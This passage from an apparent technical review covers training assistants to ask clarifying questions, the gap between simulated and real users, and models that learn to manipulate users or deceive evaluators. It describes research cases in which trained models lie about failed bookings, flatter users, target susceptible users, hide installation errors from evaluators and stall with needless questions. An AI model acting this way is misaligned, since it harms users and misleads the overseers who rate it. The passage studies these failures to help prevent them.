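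The limit should also be the same in training and in use. A team can check the limit, the template and the tokeniser together by running a recorded conversation through both the training and deployment systems and comparing the model's input token by token before each call.

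## Training a model to find out what the user wants

A coding agent that has lost a fact from its context can often reread the file, but no file contains the user's purpose. The model has to infer it from what the user writes, or ask. Training should therefore reward questions that help and discourage those that only take up the user's time.

### A conversation with a hidden goal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, describe a conversation as a POMDP whose state has a visible part and a hidden part:

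State: sₖ = (hₖ, g)

Observation: hₖ

Action: yₖ

Transition: xₖ₊₁ drawn from P(x | hₖ, yₖ, g)

Here hₖ is the conversation up to the user's k-th message, g is the user's goal, yₖ is the model's reply, and xₖ₊₁ is the user's next message. The model receives a reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn. A question is useful only if users with different goals would answer it differently.

In the date-format example, both kinds of user would say yes to "Shall I start now?", so the answer leaves the model's belief unchanged. The answer to "Does the day or the month come first?" shows which format the user wants.

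Nobody knows P for real users. The training methods below replace it with a second language model that plays the user, so what the trained model learns depends on how well that simulator imitates people.

### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. A right result earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a question costs c. Guessing then earns p on average. If the user's answer always reveals the goal, asking earns 1 − c, so the model should ask if

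1 − c > p

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 90%, as in the date-format example, so a model that is 70% sure should ask and one that is 95% sure should answer.

Real users don't always give a useful answer. If they do so with probability q, and the model otherwise falls back on its best guess, asking earns q + (1 − q)p − c. This is more than p if

q(1 − p) > c

With q = 0.5, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%. The model should still ask about files with dollar prices, where its best guess is right 72% of the time, but not about the others, where it is right 84% of the time.

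Serious mistakes have the opposite effect. If a wrong result loses L instead of earning 0, and users always answer, the condition becomes (1 − p)(1 + L) > c. If the wrong format would corrupt a database, for example, L might be 4, and the model should then ask unless it is at least 98% sure.

The model doesn't have to calculate p to learn this, as long as it trains on whole conversations and not on single replies.

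### Models that lose track of a request

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests that arrive in pieces. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards". A maths problem about making snowballs, for example, became a general question followed by separate messages with the hourly rate, the target number and the rate of melting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times.

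On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. Their best attempts, measured at the 90th percentile, were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models that received all the shards in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so the splitting had lost little information. When the instruction came in pieces, models often proposed a complete solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on that solution after the user had contradicted it.

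By the end of such a conversation, the context contains every fact the model needs, so the model is mostly failing to use information it already has. When the user repeated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it achieved with the original instruction. The simulated conversations were easier than real ones in one respect, because they always supplied all the facts eventually.

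In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models on users who also change their minds. A simulated user could reveal a detail, revise an earlier one or switch to a related task. Each conversation included two changes of each type and ended at the original benchmark problem, so the benchmark's own checker could score the final answer. The table shows percent accuracy, first for the original problem in one message and then for the changing conversation.

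| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

On maths, two late details lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy to 96.0%, while two changes of task lowered it to 87.5%. Late details lowered its accuracy more in web search, from 65% to 46%. Part of the difficulty is knowing what the user currently wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state this after each turn, it was right 98% of the time with two late details and 82% with two changes of task. But knowing the goal wasn't always enough. On database problems with changes of task, restating the correct current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from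 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached on the original problems.

In both studies, the model receives the missing facts whether or not it asks for them. The results therefore show how well models follow a user's goal, but provide little evidence about whether models ask at the right time.

### CollabLLM and simulated future turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train a model to ask by scoring each reply on the conversation that follows it. For a reply yₖ, the reward is

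MR(yₖ | hₖ, g) = E[ R*(hₖ, yₖ, later turns | g) ]

To estimate this, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with goal g and continues the conversation for a few turns. R* is a measure of task success plus a language-model judge's score for engagement, minus a penalty for length.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on writing documents, coding and maths. Their most interactive version used online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, here ranked by MR. The stronger baseline was the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. Compared with this baseline, training raised maths accuracy from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of working programs from 11.0% to 13.0%. For documents, similarity to the target text rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance, but this figure is relative, and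 most problems remained unsolved. In an ablation, rewards that accounted for later turns in the conversation worked better than the same kinds of reward based only on the immediate reply.

The trained model also asked too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. Whether training helps overall depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If a guess about an ambiguous request is right half the time and asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, then asking gains 0.4 when the request is ambiguous and loses 0.1 when it is clear. At these rates, the trained model does better overall if more than about 11% of requests are ambiguous.

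In a study with 201 crowdworkers who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### IntentRL and questions before research

A wrong guess wastes more time with a research agent, which may browse for half an hour before it delivers a report. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) trains a separate model to question the user first. Another model then turns the conversation into a detailed request for the research agent.

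The training data came from 50 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a set of research assignments with detailed marking criteria. The researchers removed constraints from each assignment and treated them as hidden intents. They added other intents from the marking criteria, such as a preferred focus or perspective. They then used a graph of possible questions to expand the 50 tasks into 2,347 dialogue turns.

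Training used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B in two stages. The first stage used the prepared dialogues, and the second added conversations with a simulated user. This simulator compared each question with the earlier conversation and the list of hidden intents, and flagged it if it was repetitive or irrelevant. Otherwise, a language model answered according to the list. The reward for a question was

2 × similarity to the nearest target intent + format score

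The format score was 1 for one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. In the second stage, repeated or irrelevant questions received a penalty instead of the similarity term.

With nine questions per conversation, 36% of the questions from the model trained with IntentRL matched a hidden intent, and the model uncovered 27% of all the intents. The best baseline, Learn-to-Ask, reached 21% and 18%. Without the second stage, IntentRL reached 23% and 20%, although its questions scored equally well on prepared dialogues. This suggests practice with a user who reacts was important.

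The reports improved too. On 50 other DeepResearch Bench tasks, OpenAI's research agent scored 36.6 without clarification, 40.3 with its own clarifying questions and 44.9 with IntentRL. But some of the hidden intents came from the same kind of criteria used to grade the reports, so the model had practised asking about the things this benchmark scores. On Rigorous Bench, which covers largely different fields, IntentRL raised the same agent's quality score from 52.8 to 55.7, slightly below the 55.9 it reached with CollabLLM.

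IntentRL also doesn't learn when to stop asking questions. It asks a fixed number, and its reward includes no penalty for taking up the user's time. Luo and colleagues chose nine after trying different numbers, and both the balance of useful questions and the reports got worse with twelve. A model that applied the threshold would ask nothing when the original request was already clear.

### ITPO and credit for individual turns

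A good question early in a conversation should get more credit than a polite closing message. Wang and Chen's method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), learns how to divide the final reward between turns. It trains a scoring model to predict the outcome of a whole conversation. The score of turn k is

uₖ = β Σₜ log( π_score(token t) / π_ref(token t) )

where the sum covers the tokens of that turn, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the original model. The scoring model learns to make the sum of all the uₖ high for successful conversations and low for failed ones. In the normalised version, turn k then receives

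R · exp(uₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/η)

where R is the final reward and η controls how evenly the method spreads it. If three turns have scores of 2, 0 and 0, η = 1 and R = 1, they receive 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on three tasks, with Qwen2.5-14B playing a student, a writer or a patient. Depending on the task, the reward was maths accuracy, similarity to a target document or a score for the medical advice, minus a small penalty for length. The table compares the normalised version with ordinary GRPO, which gives every turn the same credit, and with one that divides the reward randomly.

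| Credit under GRPO | Maths accuracy (%) | Document similarity | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random division | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Learned division | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Dividing the credit randomly among turns didn't help, so the improvement probably came from which turns received the credit. Human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the learned scores agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. However, all the performance tests used simulated users.

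### PUMA and an explicit belief about the user

These three methods leave the belief about the user implicit in the network. PUMA, which Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Know You Before You Speak*, writes it down. They tested it on counselling conversations about changing a habit, where the hidden state is the client's readiness to change: not considering it, considering it or preparing for it. After each message, PUMA updates its probabilities for these stages, predicts how the client would respond to several possible actions, and chooses the action a with the lowest

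G(a) = E[ remaining uncertainty about the client ] + E[ −log p_pref(next message) ]

The second term is small when the client's predicted message is one the designers want to hear. The first term makes learning about the client valuable in itself, whereas under the threshold rule for asking, information has value only if it could change what the model does. For example, if the date format is already certain, that rule gives no value to asking which country the user lives in, but asking could still lower G if the country is part of the hidden state.

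Using Qwen3-8B, PUMA brought 76% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52% for the best of the other automated counsellors. Removing either the belief from earlier turns or the rule for choosing actions lowered this to 62%. PUMA identified the client's current stage only slightly more often than a single long prompt did (68.9% vs. 66.7%), so much of its advantage may come from planning rather than from a more accurate belief. PUMA consists of fixed prompts, with no reinforcement learning. It also tries to change the client's state, and learning from users whose views the model changes raises separate problems.

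### How the simulator changes the lesson

A simulator determines both how common each goal is and how readily users reveal it. Suppose 95% of simulated users want the day first, but only 70% of real ones do. In training, guessing earns 0.95 and asking earns 0.9, so the model learns to guess. With real users, it then earns 0.7 when asking would have earned 0.9. Or suppose simulated users always answer questions clearly, but real ones do so only half the time. A model that is 84% sure of what the user wants learns to ask, but with real users asking earns 0.82 and guessing would earn 0.84. If simulated users nearly always state the format in their first message, the model gets few chances to learn to ask.

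There is good evidence that simulated users are too easy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and rarely showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The people were also following instructions, so customers with real problems might differ even more from the models.

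*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators for coding and writing. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing it.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how this gap affects a trained model. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and changed only the simulator. Some simulators were language models told to act like a user. Another was fine-tuned on real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of real requests, and how judges scored it out of 100 when it talked to two simulated users.

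| User in training | Wins on WildBench (%) | Score with basic role-play | Score with new fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 55.4 | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9 | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3 | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4 | 88.7 | 82.8 |

The four assistants look almost equally good when tested with the basic role-playing user. Their differences appear only with a user that none of them was trained with, so a team that tests on its training simulator would miss them. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned model did.

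The result also held with human users. In a study of 283 participants doing writing tasks, the assistant trained on basic role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%.

Role-playing simulators can still be useful, since CollabLLM used one and improved satisfaction among real users. The two experiments used different models and rewards. CollabLLM's reward included a comparison with a target document or a known answer, whereas Suh and colleagues used only language-model judges, which may have made it easier for the model to earn reward by suiting the simulator.

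Fine-tuning on human messages isn't a general solution either. In the customer-service study, UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on WildChat, scored only 62.0 for similarity to people. It had learned from open-ended chats, not from customers with an order number and a fixed goal. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely the model resembled people, not how it affected training, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Still, a team probably needs human data from its own kind of task.

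Simulators can also fail during a training run by revealing the answer too early or changing the goal. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent read the conversations during training and repair such faults. The method combines a language-model user with one that follows explicit rules about what to reveal and when. Its overall score was about 15% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. But the coding agent also changed rewards and training settings, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of better simulated users.

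### A check with real users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied an LLM health coach that seven students used with their own data. The students rated 280 replies. The researchers reweighted the recorded turns to estimate how different rules for using tools, such as web search and data analysis, would have performed. They did not train a new policy.

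Always using a tool had the highest estimated average reward, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. A policy trained on the average could have made the coach worse for these users. The estimates come from seven users and are very uncertain. The ranking also depends on how the total reward weights its parts. Without those weights, always using a tool scored lower than never using one on the objective measure.

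Ozolcer and Bae also tested a small bonus for learning about the user in the first two turns, but only with simulated users. The bonus raised the share of goals achieved from 93.5% to 97.0%, and the coach settled on a user type in 5.9 turns instead of 6.4. But with or without the bonus, the coach identified the correct type only about 5% of the time, out of just four types, so the extra success probably didn't come from understanding the users better.

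## When the model can change the user it learns from

A simulated user in training usually keeps the same goal for a whole conversation, but a real person's goal may change. An assistant's replies can change someone's mood, beliefs and preferences, which affect how that person rates the next reply. A model that trains on these ratings can therefore earn more reward by giving better answers or by making the user easier to please.

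### A two-turn example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to review a business plan and later a revised version, and rates each review from 0 to 10. At first the user is critical and would rate an honest review 7 and a flattering one 5. A flattering review leaves the user wanting more praise, and the user would then rate an honest review 3 and a flattering one 10.

| First review | Second review | Ratings | Total |
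|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 7 + 7 | 14 |
| Honest | Flattering | 7 + 5 | 12 |
| Flattering | Honest | 5 + 3 | 8 |
| Flattering | Flattering | 5 + 10 | 15 |

Training on the total score teaches the model to flatter the user in both reviews. With their original preferences, the user would have given those two reviews only 10 points in total, compared with 14 for two honest reviews.

If training instead rewards each reply with only its own rating, an honest first review earns 7 and a flattering one 5. The model learns to be honest with a critical user, who then stays critical. This removes the incentive to change the user, but only if flattery changes the user after the rating. If it changes the user immediately and earns a 10, training on single replies favours it too. The later rating must also not count towards the first reply indirectly, for example through how a team chooses between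 model versions. The model will still flatter users who already want praise.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

In a 2024 experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, to please simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy talk:** the user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and wants encouragement. The model replies once.
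- **Booking assistance:** the model tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error.
- **Action advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, may then do it, and rates the model's later reply as well.
- **Political questions:** the user's question reveals a political view. The model replies once.

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each training round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations by average rating as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely without needing two answers to the same prompt. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

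Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

Only the action-advice environment directly tests whether a model will change a user to get better ratings later. Users in that environment who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. In therapy talk, the model had no later rating to gain, so it was exploiting a wish the user already had. The model's lies about bookings worked because the user couldn't see the tool's output. Evaluators with incomplete information have the same problem. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training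 was unstable and harm did not increase much, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term influence.

### How the model found the susceptible users

Most people with a gambling problem probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population of users. The model received notes on each user, which implied that some were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

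The averaging result explains why such a small group was enough. Suppose susceptible users give encouragement 10 and good advice 4, while other users give them 2 and 8. If the context contains no clue, encouragement earns 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.16 on average, and good advice earns 7.92. But if the notes identify a susceptible user, encouragement earns 10 and good advice only 4. With these ratings, encouragement pays whenever the user is more than 50% likely to be susceptible. Starting from 2%, that takes a clue more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others. The size of the group affects how often training includes such a user, but not which reply scores best once the context gives the user away. (KTO used only the extreme ratings here, so the formula gives the direction of training and not the exact updates.)

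The model can also learn to target susceptible users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target susceptible users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation, the same skill that a good clarifying question requires. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

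Such targeting is hard to detect with general tests. The harmful models scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt signals. When 2% of users were susceptible, the small differences disappeared.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried adding public safety data to every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, probably because few of the examples resembled a conversation with a susceptible user. It also improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

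They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. This filtering often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In booking assistance, the judge could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

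*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses similar groups of users and finds that safety training can make harm either more or less likely, depending on how the environment is designed. Multi-turn training alone isn't a remedy either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained in conversations with simulated users kept raising its score from the reward model, while its score on a separate benchmark rose at first and then fell. It learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. That reward model was fixed, so the result doesn't concern changes in the user.

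*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made small models better at changing a simulated listener's beliefs, even when the listener was a model they had not trained with. In experiments with people, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that manipulative replies to users' goodbyes kept them talking longer, partly by making them angry. A reward for engagement can therefore increase as the user's mood gets worse.

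### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

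Automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward.

This is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model and that user approval is a weak check on it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the evidence doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the model had learned to change users or single out susceptible ones. The new ratings signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's similar behaviour, because the chatbot was validating users' delusions by March 2025, before the update, according to The Decoder's report on a New York Times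 investigation.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That helps if users eventually tire of flattery, but in the business-plan example, flattery earned more reward because the horizon was longer. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. People may return because the product is useful or because they have become attached to it. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some of the model's remaining users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold (Fortune, 2026).

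Other data suggest the same problem with ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that, among rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, those with the potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

Developers differ on whether to train directly on user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model on "Love" reactions from users of Meta AI and combines it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, partly because users seldom give a "Love" reaction to a refusal, even a justified one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) does not use models of user reactions as a direct reward, because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and to leave clarifying questions unrated. It still uses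 these models to help choose between sampled answers.

Cursor trains its coding model on live user reactions, and in an A/B test this reduced follow-up messages from dissatisfied users by 3.13%. But according to daily.dev's summary, the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. User feedback can therefore encourage useless questions, even though it can discourage useful ones in a different product.

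### Whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the user's changing state to the MDP:

(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ), with sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ drawn from T(s′, θ′ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here θ covers whatever affects the person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. Observing θ perfectly would not determine which reward function to use. In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. To maximise the sum of his ratings over more than two turns, the system should convert him. But Bob's original self would want the system never to show him such material, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so.

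Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows each one applied to the business plan, assuming the user would have stayed critical without the assistant and gives 0 when the assistant does nothing.

| Objective | Whose rating counts | Best reviews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each turn | Flattering | Can reward changing the user |
| Final | The user at the end | Flattering | Ignores earlier objections |
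| Initial | The user at the start | Honest | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the AI | Honest | Gives up on improving that development |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each turn, with no influence allowed | Honest | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | The user now, ignoring later turns | Honest | Allows influence that pays at once |
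| Privileged | A version of the user that the designer selects | Depends on the choice | Someone must choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the AI | Either | May permit only inaction |

ParetoUD doesn't settle whether reviews should be honest or flattering here, because both selves prefer either kind to no review. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction.

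Using the initial preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one against his later wishes.

Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human feedback resembles the final objective, because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles the real-time objective. For a simple class of problems with one irreversible change, they prove that a long enough horizon makes influence optimal if the user's average rating is higher after the change than it could ever be without it. A short horizon carries the opposite risk, because the system chooses clickbait to win the next click. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait because it erodes trust.

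### Reactions that the model can't see

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) ask how a system can learn efficiently from a person whose reactions are hidden. They give the person an internal state u, such as amusement or frustration, so the reward is r(s, u, a). The learner sees neither u nor the reward, only noisy feedback such as a thumbs-up. Unlike the hidden state in a POMDP, u may depend on the whole conversation so far.

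As in the puzzles, there are too many possible histories to treat each one as a separate state. Kausik and colleagues prove better guarantees for algorithms that use the history to estimate rewards but predict the next visible state from the current one alone. More frequent feedback can help even more. A learner may have to try 10 billion combinations to open a ten-digit lock that gives feedback only at the end, but 100 attempts are enough if the lock clicks reliably after each correct digit.

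However, their objective adds up the rewards as the person experiences them, so it is the real-time objective in the table. In the business-plan example, an algorithm that learned the user's reactions faster would also learn sooner that flattery increases the reward.

### Memory between conversations

Many assistants store notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. The notes then become part of the state, along with whatever the user remembers or has come to believe. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains agents across several episodes, keeping the transcript so that they can learn from earlier attempts. Each new episode resets the environment but keeps its rules and rewards the same. Starting a new chat doesn't reset the user this way. If the return covers several conversations, the business-plan example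 applies with conversations in place of turns.

Rewarding each conversation separately should remove that incentive, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how it can return. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. In the paper's test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next reward by 1. The agent can't observe its previous choice and trains only on the immediate reward, so it should learn to defect.

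A simple policy-gradient agent did not learn to cooperate, but agents trained with population-based training often did. This method trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated in one round did better in the next, so the selection favoured them. Even without this selection, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperating tended to coincide with the better hidden state.

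In a simulated news recommender, the same selection step made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests more. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender. A chatbot team could create a similar selection step by training on single replies and then keeping whichever model version brings the most users back after a month.

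Newer tests show that memory can make models more sycophantic even without further training. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions. Sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher with memory than when the conversation was in the context. This seemed to happen mainly because the systems saved short extracts from the user's messages, which preserved the misconception but dropped the correction. Three simple changes to a memory system greatly reduced the problem without harming its recall of facts.

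In *PersistBench* (2026), models repeated false beliefs from a stored profile when answering factual questions, even when the user had not pressured them. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines agents that write their own memories and suggests testing filters on what they may save. These benchmarks measure how models use memories, not whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to write notes that raise its future ratings. A test of that would train two copies of a model that writes its own notes, one with rewards that stop at the end of each conversation and one with rewards that continue into the next.

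## When the evaluator and the model see different things

A model can also earn better ratings without changing the user if the evaluator can't check what it did. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, for example, lied about failed bookings. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the model sees the full state, while the evaluator sees only part of it and compares episodes honestly, by fixed values. Training can still go wrong, because the evaluator rates what probably happened and the algorithm treats this as a rating of what did happen.

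### Rewarding how an episode looks

Let τ be the sequence of states in an episode, G(τ) its true return, and o = O(τ) what the evaluator observes of it. Several sequences may produce the same observation. The evaluator's belief B(τ | o) is the probability of each sequence given the observation, and the belief matrix B holds these probabilities, with one row per observation and one column per sequence. The evaluator then values an observation at

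(B·G)(o) = Σ_τ B(τ | o) G(τ)

and prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the option that seems better.

With enough comparisons, these probabilities determine the difference in value between any two observations. Standard reward learning assumes that the evaluator saw τ itself, so it assigns those values to the sequences. Up to a constant, it learns

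G_obs(τ) = (B·G)(O(τ))

Reinforcement learning then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under the policy, which measures how good the episodes look to the evaluator. The true objective is J(π), the average of G under the policy.

The evaluator's value has the same form as the belief reward ρ in the robot problem and is safe to maximise under a similar condition. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons correctly from an accurate model of the environment. But real evaluators form their expectations from past behaviour, which training then changes.

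### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each sequence, the evaluator's overestimate and underestimate are

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

Averaging these over a policy's episodes gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults of a policy relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs. The policy looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more.
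- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is J. The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but the policy does worse.

Overjustification can be hard to recognise as a fault because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with an advisor proving that last week's work was thorough, with no time left to plan the next steps.

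Their Theorem 4.5 covers deterministic observations. Let π* be a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise J_obs, and let π_obs maximise J_obs without being truly optimal. Then, relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G for every sequence. Averaging gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must go up too, so Ē⁺ has risen or Ē⁻ has fallen. If Ē⁺ has risen, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ has fallen, it meets the definition of overjustification, since J is lower.

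Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. The theorem also doesn't predict how often training goes wrong or by how much.

### A failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a working CUDA installation is worth 10 more, and a failed one loses 5. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, while a success still appears. A hidden failure loses 5 + r, where r is the evaluator's extra dislike of concealment.

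If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure. The table shows average returns when CUDA installs successfully half the time and r = 1.

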